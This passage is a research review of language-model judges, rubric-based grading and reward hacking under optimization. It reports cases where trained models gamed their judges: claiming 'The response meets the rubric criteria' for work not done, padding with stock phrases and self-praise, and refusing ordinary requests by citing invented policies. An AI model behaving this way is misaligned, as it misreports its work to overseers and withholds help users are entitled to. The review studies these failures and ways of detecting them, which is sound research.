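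Averaged over the ten questions, agreement (again measured by weighted kappa) was 0.49 without a rubric and 0.55 with the experts' rubrics. Rubrics that Qwen wrote from a detailed five-step procedure gave only 0.43, so these rubrics were worse than none. Revision raised that figure to 0.57. The best average, 0.62, came from revising a one-sentence instruction to write a rubric. The revisions used human scores on the same questions, which gave the revised versions an advantage.

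The experts' rubrics lowered agreement on four of the ten questions, though on one of them by only 0.001. Another of the four asked graders to judge how critical a stance the student took, which is a matter of degree. Here the longer instructions caused trouble, because they told Qwen to identify the key elements of a good answer and match them to scores. With the medium-length version, revision made the required elements stricter:

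| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Human gave 0, Qwen gave 1 | 51 | 9 |
| Human gave 1, Qwen gave 0 | 11 | 82 |
| Agreement with human scores | 0.525 | 0.480 |

Qwen had stopped giving credit for partial understanding. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instructions had led it to count elements instead of making an overall judgment. On the same question, revising the one-sentence instruction raised agreement from 0.348 to 0.598, well above the 0.433 without a rubric. A rubric could therefore help in judging a matter of degree, as long as the instructions did not reduce that judgment to a list of elements.

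### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

Judges can also identify an error correctly and still give the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* compared four judges with expert graders on 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 mathematics problems. The judges had a rubric with points for each step and analysed the steps before giving a total. The best judge matched the expert's score exactly on 37.9% of the solutions. A second human graded 50 of the solutions, and the two human scores matched on 82% of them.

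In one solution, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a major error but gave credit for later steps that were consistent with the wrong function. It awarded 11 of 14 points, while the expert awarded 2. In another solution, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both errors but gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

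The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, but the problem was common. In 26 of the 64 solutions where Gemini was off by at least two points, the disagreement was about how severely to penalize a mistake. Adding an instruction to verify the solution before scoring raised the share of errors this large from 28.7% to 34.8%.

Gemini did much better on solutions that language models wrote for the same problems, matching the expert's score on 67.6% of them. The student results may therefore understate how well it would grade other models.

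### Reliable but insensitive judges

Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor to guess which of two answers people had preferred from surface features alone, such as length and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a common test of AI judges, where random guessing would match 50%. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing what the answers said.

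The study separates reliability, which means giving steady results, from validity, which means measuring the intended quality. A valid judge $J$ should keep its verdict on a text $x$ after an edit that preserves the quality in question and change it after an edit that alters that quality. This gives two measures:

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(x')\big) \text{ when the edit preserves the quality}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(x')\big) \text{ when the edit changes it}$$

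Here $x'$ is the edited text. Neither $S$ nor $R$ means much alone, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an $R$ of 1 but an $S$ of 0.

Chen and colleagues used edited text to test seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only formatting, tone or clause order. Others widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it sound more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled every edited pair, and the researchers kept only the edits that at least two labellers read as intended.

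With each judge's cut-off set to keep $S$ at 0.90 or higher, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The judges almost never flagged harmless edits, but they missed about two-thirds of the real changes. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the real changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. Judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time but a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. A looser cut-off would have caught more real changes but also produced more false alarms.

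This test covers only one criterion, so it does not compare criterion scores with overall verdicts. But a rubric item about overclaiming would have the same blind spot.

### Which conditions favour each signal

Separate criterion scores are most useful when a judge can check the parts of quality one at a time. The rubrics for RAND's biology answers had between 1 and 22 items, and the error of item-by-item scoring was lower for longer rubrics, although few answers had very long ones. Separate scores also help when developers have enough human grades to learn how much weight to give each criterion, as in RULERS's work on essays.

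An overall verdict has an advantage, at least in principle, when the parts of an answer interact. Suppose a proof deserves credit only if its first step is right ($c_1 = 1$) and its conclusion follows ($c_2 = 1$), so that its quality is $c_1c_2$. No weighted sum of $c_1$ and $c_2$ can reproduce this score. A proof with only one part right should get 0, which forces both weights to be 0, but then a fully correct proof also gets 0. An overall verdict can take the dependence into account, though Gemini's score of 11 out of 14 shows that a judge may fail to. The rubric's author can also write the dependence into a criterion, such as "proves the inequality for the correct function".

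A list of required points, written before the judge sees the answer, is better than an overall verdict for catching omissions. If the list includes points a good answer doesn't need, the judge will penalize answers for leaving them out.

Weaker judges seem to gain more from explicit structure. On ASQA, splitting the reference instead of using the holistic rubric added 21 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 17 for Gemini Flash Lite, but only 12.5 for the stronger Opus 4.6. Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics bring smaller judges closer to human preferences. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may benefit less. However, general ability does not guarantee good grading. In *RealMath-Eval*, GPT-5.2 was off by at least two points on 41% of student solutions, compared with 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

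## What happens when models are optimized for an overall score

A judge's agreement with human graders on a fixed set of answers shows how well it grades what models normally write. Optimizing a model for the judge's score changes what the model writes, so a weakness in the judge that is too rare to lower its accuracy on ordinary answers can dominate the results after optimization.

### Measuring gameability

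Researchers measure how gameable a signal is by following two scores as the pressure grows: the optimized score and that of a reference kept out of optimization. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also measured how far optimization had moved a model's output probabilities from their starting point, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n selection it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for four candidates and about 10 for 60,000, the most they tried. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the reference score for best-of-n followed the curve

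$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The reference score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, while the optimized score keeps rising.

The size of the gap between the two scores is harder to interpret than the shape of the curves, because a gap can have several causes:

| Cause of the gap | Gap as pressure grows | Reference score |
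|---|---|---|
| The judge is equally lenient to every answer | Stays the same | Rises |
| The judge makes random errors | Widens | Rises, but more slowly |
| The judge has a weakness that outputs can exploit | Widens | Stalls or falls |

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer wins. Random error does more harm. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The gap between score and expected quality grows with the score, but expected quality still rises by half as much as the score does, so this kind of error never makes stronger optimization harmful.

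The clearest sign of gaming is a reference score that falls while the optimized score rises. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this divergence and never interprets the size of the gap between the scores, because a fixed bias in either judge could not make them move in opposite directions.

The effect also depends on the kind of optimization. Selection leaves the model unchanged and can only pick from what it already writes. A search for better prompts produces instructions that affect every later answer. Training changes the model, so outputs that were once too rare for selection to find can become the norm.

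### Why a correlation of 0.47 was worth so little

Landesberg's best-of-4 experiment shows that selection by an overall score can perform poorly without any gaming. Despite their overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, GPT-5's scores captured only 21.0% of the possible gain, where

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best pick} - \text{random pick}}$$

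Each term is the average reference label of the chosen answers. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The correlation looks better than this because it mostly reflects differences between prompts. On some prompts all the answers are poor, and GPT-5 and the labels tended to agree on which prompts those were. Landesberg found that differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Those shares, with the correlation of 0.27 within prompts, imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages:

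$$\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} \times 0.53 + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27 \approx 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47$$

Only the 0.06 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt their average score, its correlation with the labels would have risen slightly, to about 0.48, but choosing answers by those scores would have been no better than chance.

The same effect makes some apparent improvements useless. Landesberg rescaled several judges' scores to fit the labels better, without changing their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the share of the gain captured fell by 0.3 percentage points. Including a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the other four answers.

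Other judges did better. On a sample of 500 prompts, the share captured ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose correlation within prompts was 0.70. Overall scores therefore don't always give poor results, though the task may be harder when all the candidates come from one model, as they usually do in practice. In a pilot with candidates from one model, the judge captured 2.2%, but the pilot covered only 24 prompts.

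None of this is evidence of gaming. GPT-5's picks were still better than random ones, and Landesberg did not test whether more candidates would make them worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where adding candidates starts to reduce true quality the hacking threshold. They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to belong to an answer that the judge has overrated. Instead of rising and then falling, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

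### A prompt search that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a clear case of gaming in a system that checks contracts for policy violations. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to raise its scores. One rewrite made the system surround every explanation with stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

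Each contract clause in this case had three separate results: whether the system agreed with a human reviewer that the clause was a violation, whether it flagged roughly the same words, and whether its explanation meant the same as the reviewer's. The judge supplied only the last of these, as a pass or fail. It gave neither an overall verdict nor a weighted rubric score, so the case shows that a search can game a single narrow criterion, but not that overall scores are easier to game than rubrics. Keeping the results separate helped expose the problem, because a combined score could have made the jump look like progress.

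Some of the extra passes may have been deserved. Wahi reports that the judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If that happened often, the 23.1% was too low, and the stock phrases partly corrected it while also exploiting the judge's reliance on expected wording.

The samples were also small, with fewer than 20 cases in each suite of policy checks, and the results come from single runs. No number of cases below 20 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates cover different numbers of explanations.

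### Training on a single score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested overall scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing. The judges' scores then served as the reward for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b rescored those models' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

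The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and whether its scores later revealed gaming.

| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Gaming visible to gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.860 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | No |
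| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | No |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome. Two judges had almost identical agreement (0.860 and 0.859) but opposite results. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the fall in the gold-standard score and allowed a higher peak, but every model trained on them eventually gamed its judge, and most reached the maximum reward of 9. Penalizing the models for moving away from their starting point did not prevent the gaming either.

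The gold-standard scores of models trained with the two judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests by citing an invented policy and added text praising the refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the refusal as correct and gave it a 9.

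The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, placing the model above Gemini 2.5. Its score on the benchmark's hard prompts was lower, at 39.1%. Liu and colleagues added rules against the trick to gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but that model still failed to detect it.

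A small gap between the training judge and the reference is therefore reassuring only if they don't share the same weaknesses. In this experiment they clearly did, because the training judges had learned from the reference. GPT-4.1 may not have been a fully independent check either, since it is also an OpenAI model. The reference and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and a stronger judge from late 2026 might have caught the refusals. But someone relying on the two scores alone would have concluded that reasoning had stopped the gaming.

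### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether scoring with a rubric gives a better training reward than an overall score given without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the versions with a rubric, the judge read the criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10, a method called implicit aggregation.

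| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

For comparison, training the model to imitate expert answers directly gave 20.4%. A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points and a rubric alone by 8.1, while a rubric based on the reference raised it by 12.0. Much of the rubric's benefit therefore overlaps with that of showing the judge a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly surpassed the reference-based score, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Their scores for what appears to be the same rubric condition differ by 1.3 points between two experiments (35.9%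 and 37.2%), so a gap of 0.3 points means little.

Rubrics may help partly by passing on medical knowledge from the stronger model that wrote them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model, still led to a score of 31.9%. Requirements specific to each prompt seem to help even when a weak model writes them. In a separate experiment, a fixed list of four general requirements, such as being concise and correct, did worse.

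That experiment used about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. Implicit aggregation improved the HealthBench result by up to a relative 31% over an overall score with no rubric. It also beat explicit aggregation, though Gunjal and colleagues tried only one set of hand-picked weights for the latter. The weights may not have mattered much. In a further test on HealthBench, the result was 37.2% with importance labels in the rubrics, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Later studies compare implicit and explicit aggregation in more detail.

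Another test, which involved no training, used 3,027 pairs of answers. Each pair had an answer that clinicians had approved and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by removing a warning or making a dosage vague. Judges of several sizes scored both answers from 1 to 10. With a rubric, every judge gave the approved answer the higher score more often, and the smaller judges improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less. If the other rubrics drew on the same approved answers, they would have listed many of the details that the edits removed. The test may therefore measure how well judges spot a missing detail more than how well they choose between two independently written answers.

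Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge that supplied the reward:

| Judge during training | Score of trained model, without rubric | With rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The rubric helped most with the smallest Qwen judge and made almost no difference with the 14B one. The scores span 2.9 points with a rubric and 3.4 without one, which is thin evidence for Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that rubrics make results more consistent across judges.

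### Are rubrics harder to game?

These results do not establish that a rubric makes a reward harder to game, because HealthBench is itself a rubric. A model rewarded for covering a list of points should do well on a test that counts points covered, whether or not its answers are better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so there was no separate reference judge to show whether the model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. The published results compare finished models and do not show whether quality peaked and fell during training.

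The only test without a rubric was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation beat the rubric-free score there by up to a relative 7%, or about two percentage points for a model that answers a third of the questions correctly. The improvement suggests that the model learned more from the rubric than how to satisfy rubrics. It doesn't show that the reward was harder to game, because a gameable reward can also produce real improvement at first.

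Yang and colleagues checked the training judge against a stronger one. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation, again using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak. Grading with GPT-4o-mini alone, as Gunjal and colleagues did, would have shown continued improvement on the medical test. Part of the problem is that judges give credit for individual criteria that a response doesn't meet, which Mahmoud and colleagues also found.

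A rubric also gives little protection against biases outside its criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a rubric-based reward, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, whereas training without it raised it to 47.4%. Because the researchers added the bonus themselves, the experiment shows how models exploit such a bias but not how often real judges have one.

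Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same kind of judge with and without a rubric. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the non-reasoning Qwen3-14B judge, both when training the judge and when using its scores as the reward. The rubric raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers from 0.878 to 0.897, slightly above the best reasoning judge in the earlier table. Models trained on its scores still gamed it, much as models had gamed the judge without a rubric.

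## How training exploits errors on single criteria

A rubric that lists the right criteria can still produce a bad reward if the judge is wrong about whether an answer meets them. If the judge accepts a vague sentence as an explanation of a risk, the model earns the points without explaining anything, and training makes vague sentences more common. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by having stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

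### The weak judge and the strong judge

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did each training run twice with the same settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger and more expensive. Every 25 steps, the reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test prompts per subject.

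The two training judges differed clearly before training began. This table compares their judgments of the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority view:

| Judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Credited what the panel rejected | Rejected what the panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
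| | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Most of the weak judge's errors were too generous, and generous errors are the ones a model can profit from.

Every judge graded a whole rubric in one call, so a halo effect could have caused some of the errors. It was probably not the main cause, because in a separate test on medical answers that experts had graded, judging each criterion alone changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

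### The exploitation rate

The training judge's score can rise because the model has improved or because it has found more of the judge's errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has just started to credit, and ask how many of those credits the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as unmet.

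Here is an invented example with four criteria from the bicarbonate rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Panel members who credit it now | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | No → yes | 3 of 3 | New credit, accepted |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes → yes | 3 of 3 | None, since the credit is not new |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No → yes | 0 of 3 | New credit, rejected |
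| Shows the calculation | 3 | No → yes | 1 of 3 | New credit, accepted |

The new credits have a total weight of 12, and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a total weight of 4, so the rate is 33%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 58%.

The results for the four training runs were:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
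| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting values are weak evidence about the effect of training, because the weak judge also made many errors on the untrained model's answers. Counting only new credits also selects borderline cases, since a criterion that every answer clearly meets never counts as new.

The error rate alone can rise without any increase in the number of errors. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 40 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 40% to 67%, but the number of wrong credits stays the same. However, Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of errors also grew, and scores from outside the training set-up also suggest this.

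### What happened to quality

GPT-4.1 graded the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The last row gives the panel's own score for the model trained with the weak judge.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, weak judge | 21.4% | 25.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 28.0% | 27.7% |
| HealthBench, strong judge | 21.4% | 26.6% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.6% |
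| Panel's score, weak judge | 24.6% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell 1.5 points, which is 19% of its earlier gain by my calculation from the scores Mahmoud and colleagues report, though they put the loss at 25%. The training judge's score kept rising during this decline. The weak judge's errors made the second half of training unproductive, but the model still finished 6.3 HealthBench points above where it started. Each result comes from a single run, and another run might peak at a different step.

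Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models got higher scores from the panel.

### How far to trust the panel

These results depend on the panel being right when it rejects a credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and the training judges with experts' pass-or-fail decisions on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

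The strong judge therefore agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did. When it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, it may often have been right, so the 15% to 28% of credits that the panel disputed in its runs could largely be differences of opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as disputed only if all three panel members reject it, but the rates could still be too high if all three are too strict in the same way.

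The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, since that judge agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench score of the model trained with it fell. But the experts graded answers by GPT-4 models, so nobody has compared the panel with experts on answers from a model that had learned to exploit a judge.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, and a smaller model sorted the cases into those kinds. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

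| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | "Give 150 mEq", with no time |
| Unstated content counts as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the first correction is only partial | "Start with a partial correction", with no reason |
| A loose match is enough | 29.4% | Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | "The base deficit is a useful measure of acid-base balance" |

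The first kind of error broke an explicit instruction in the grading prompt to pass a criterion only if the answer met all of it. In nearly all of these errors, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another. Only about 3% of all cases involved accepting too few items from a list.

The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics, not weaknesses specific to one model. That is plausible, but the same two models described and sorted all the cases, and their habits could make the proportions look more alike than they were. The boundaries between error types are also unclear, since a missing reason could count as unstated content or as the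 missing half of a compound criterion.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also earn credit by claiming to have done what the rubric asks. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on how close particles can be. The model described a derivation it had not written, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received a perfect score of 1.000.

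This model first learned to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric, then trained on the rubric score. After 600 steps of the second stage, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for this kind of language. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

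A different first stage almost avoided the problem. The model wrote its own answers, and a larger model that could see the rubric supplied target probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The first stage can therefore affect whether reinforcement learning exploits an error in the judge, even when the judge and the rubrics are the same.

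The large drop after regrading also shows that the judge could recognize the trick once someone had described it. But developers have to notice a trick before they can write an instruction describing it.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's errors in advance, so it is hard to say when a model starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the test environment behind the self-praise experiment, to get around this. It uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only for a planted feature:

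$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. CHERRL records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the model starts earning the bonus instead of improving.

Training can exploit credit wrongly given on a single criterion in much the same way, but the reward usually rises by less. In the bicarbonate rubric, a phrase that always made the judge wrongly award the points for one five-point criterion would add 5/22, or 0.23, to the reward.

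The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable requirements. With each dataset, they planted four biases, one at a time, that gave a bonus for particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus clearly inflated the average reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. Two runs showed no hacking, probably because the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

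Wang and colleagues suspected that a model finds a bias sooner if the feature it favors already tends to appear in good answers. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.30/0.70), or 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in successful answers.

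| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the order fits the idea perfectly, but each dataset has only three runs. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship also held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their numbers do not support this. They varied the bonus for only two biases, the fixed format on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, "feel free" had the lower odds ratio, but the model exploited it much earlier. The odds ratio may be useful for comparing biases within one dataset, but it does not seem to predict the step at which exploitation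 starts in general.

Once hacking had started, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. The share of high-scoring answers with "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, while the share with the fixed format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could produce the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

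These results imply that a short test run can miss a judge's weakness. A developer who found no self-praise after 400 training steps could reasonably conclude that the judge was not vulnerable to it, even though the model would start exploiting that weakness 60 to 80 steps later.

### Noticing it during training

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, needs no judge. The model writes ten answers to a test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

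$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the model gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

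The comparison works because the model was good at following a rubric it could see. Before training, the panel scored its medical answers 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt. Without the rubric, training with the weak judge never raised that score above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so they made a stable target.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, when the panel's score also stopped improving. For the three model sizes in medicine, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Checkpoints picked by the training judge's score were 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. Choosing by the gap therefore gave a better stopping point, but the benefit was modest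 in these runs.

The gap compares the model with its own attempt to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect whether the rubric itself is training the model in the wrong direction. This matters because Mahmoud and colleagues also found that judges without a rubric often preferred the untrained model, even when training had used the strong judge.

Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that reads the training logs, with access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down the step where it began to spread. Across the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent was off from the reference starting step by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error on the gradual format run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was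 off by an average of 33 steps with the same underlying model. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

The agent cost about five cents per run, far less than a frontier panel. But all six runs in the test contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted features were also mostly visible patterns, such as a repeated phrase. Counting such patterns would not reveal an omission, such as a recommendation given without a reason.

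### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about imperfect judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges and graded the results with three frontier models. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.16. Training with Gemma-4-26B raised this to 0.34, and no other judge raised it further, although several agreed better with the frontier models on individual criteria.

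A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict poor training results either. Qwen3-8B agreed with them about as well as Gemma-4-26B did, but training with Qwen3-8B as the judge lowered the score to 0.08. The researchers do not know why.

These results may not conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, because the runs were much shorter. The HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps of 120 prompts each. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about 130 prompts per step, and the models trained with the weak and strong judges were only 1.1 points apart on HealthBench at step 100, but 3.9 points apart by step 450. Someone who stopped at step 100 could have concluded that the weak judge was good enough, which was nearly true for a run of that length. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not test for reward hacking or try longer training.

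### Are small questions safe questions?

Using small questions has some merit because each one leaves a judge little room for error, and a mistake on one criterion affects only a fraction of the reward. If errors were random, they would also partly cancel across a long rubric, and a model could raise its expected score only by meeting more criteria.

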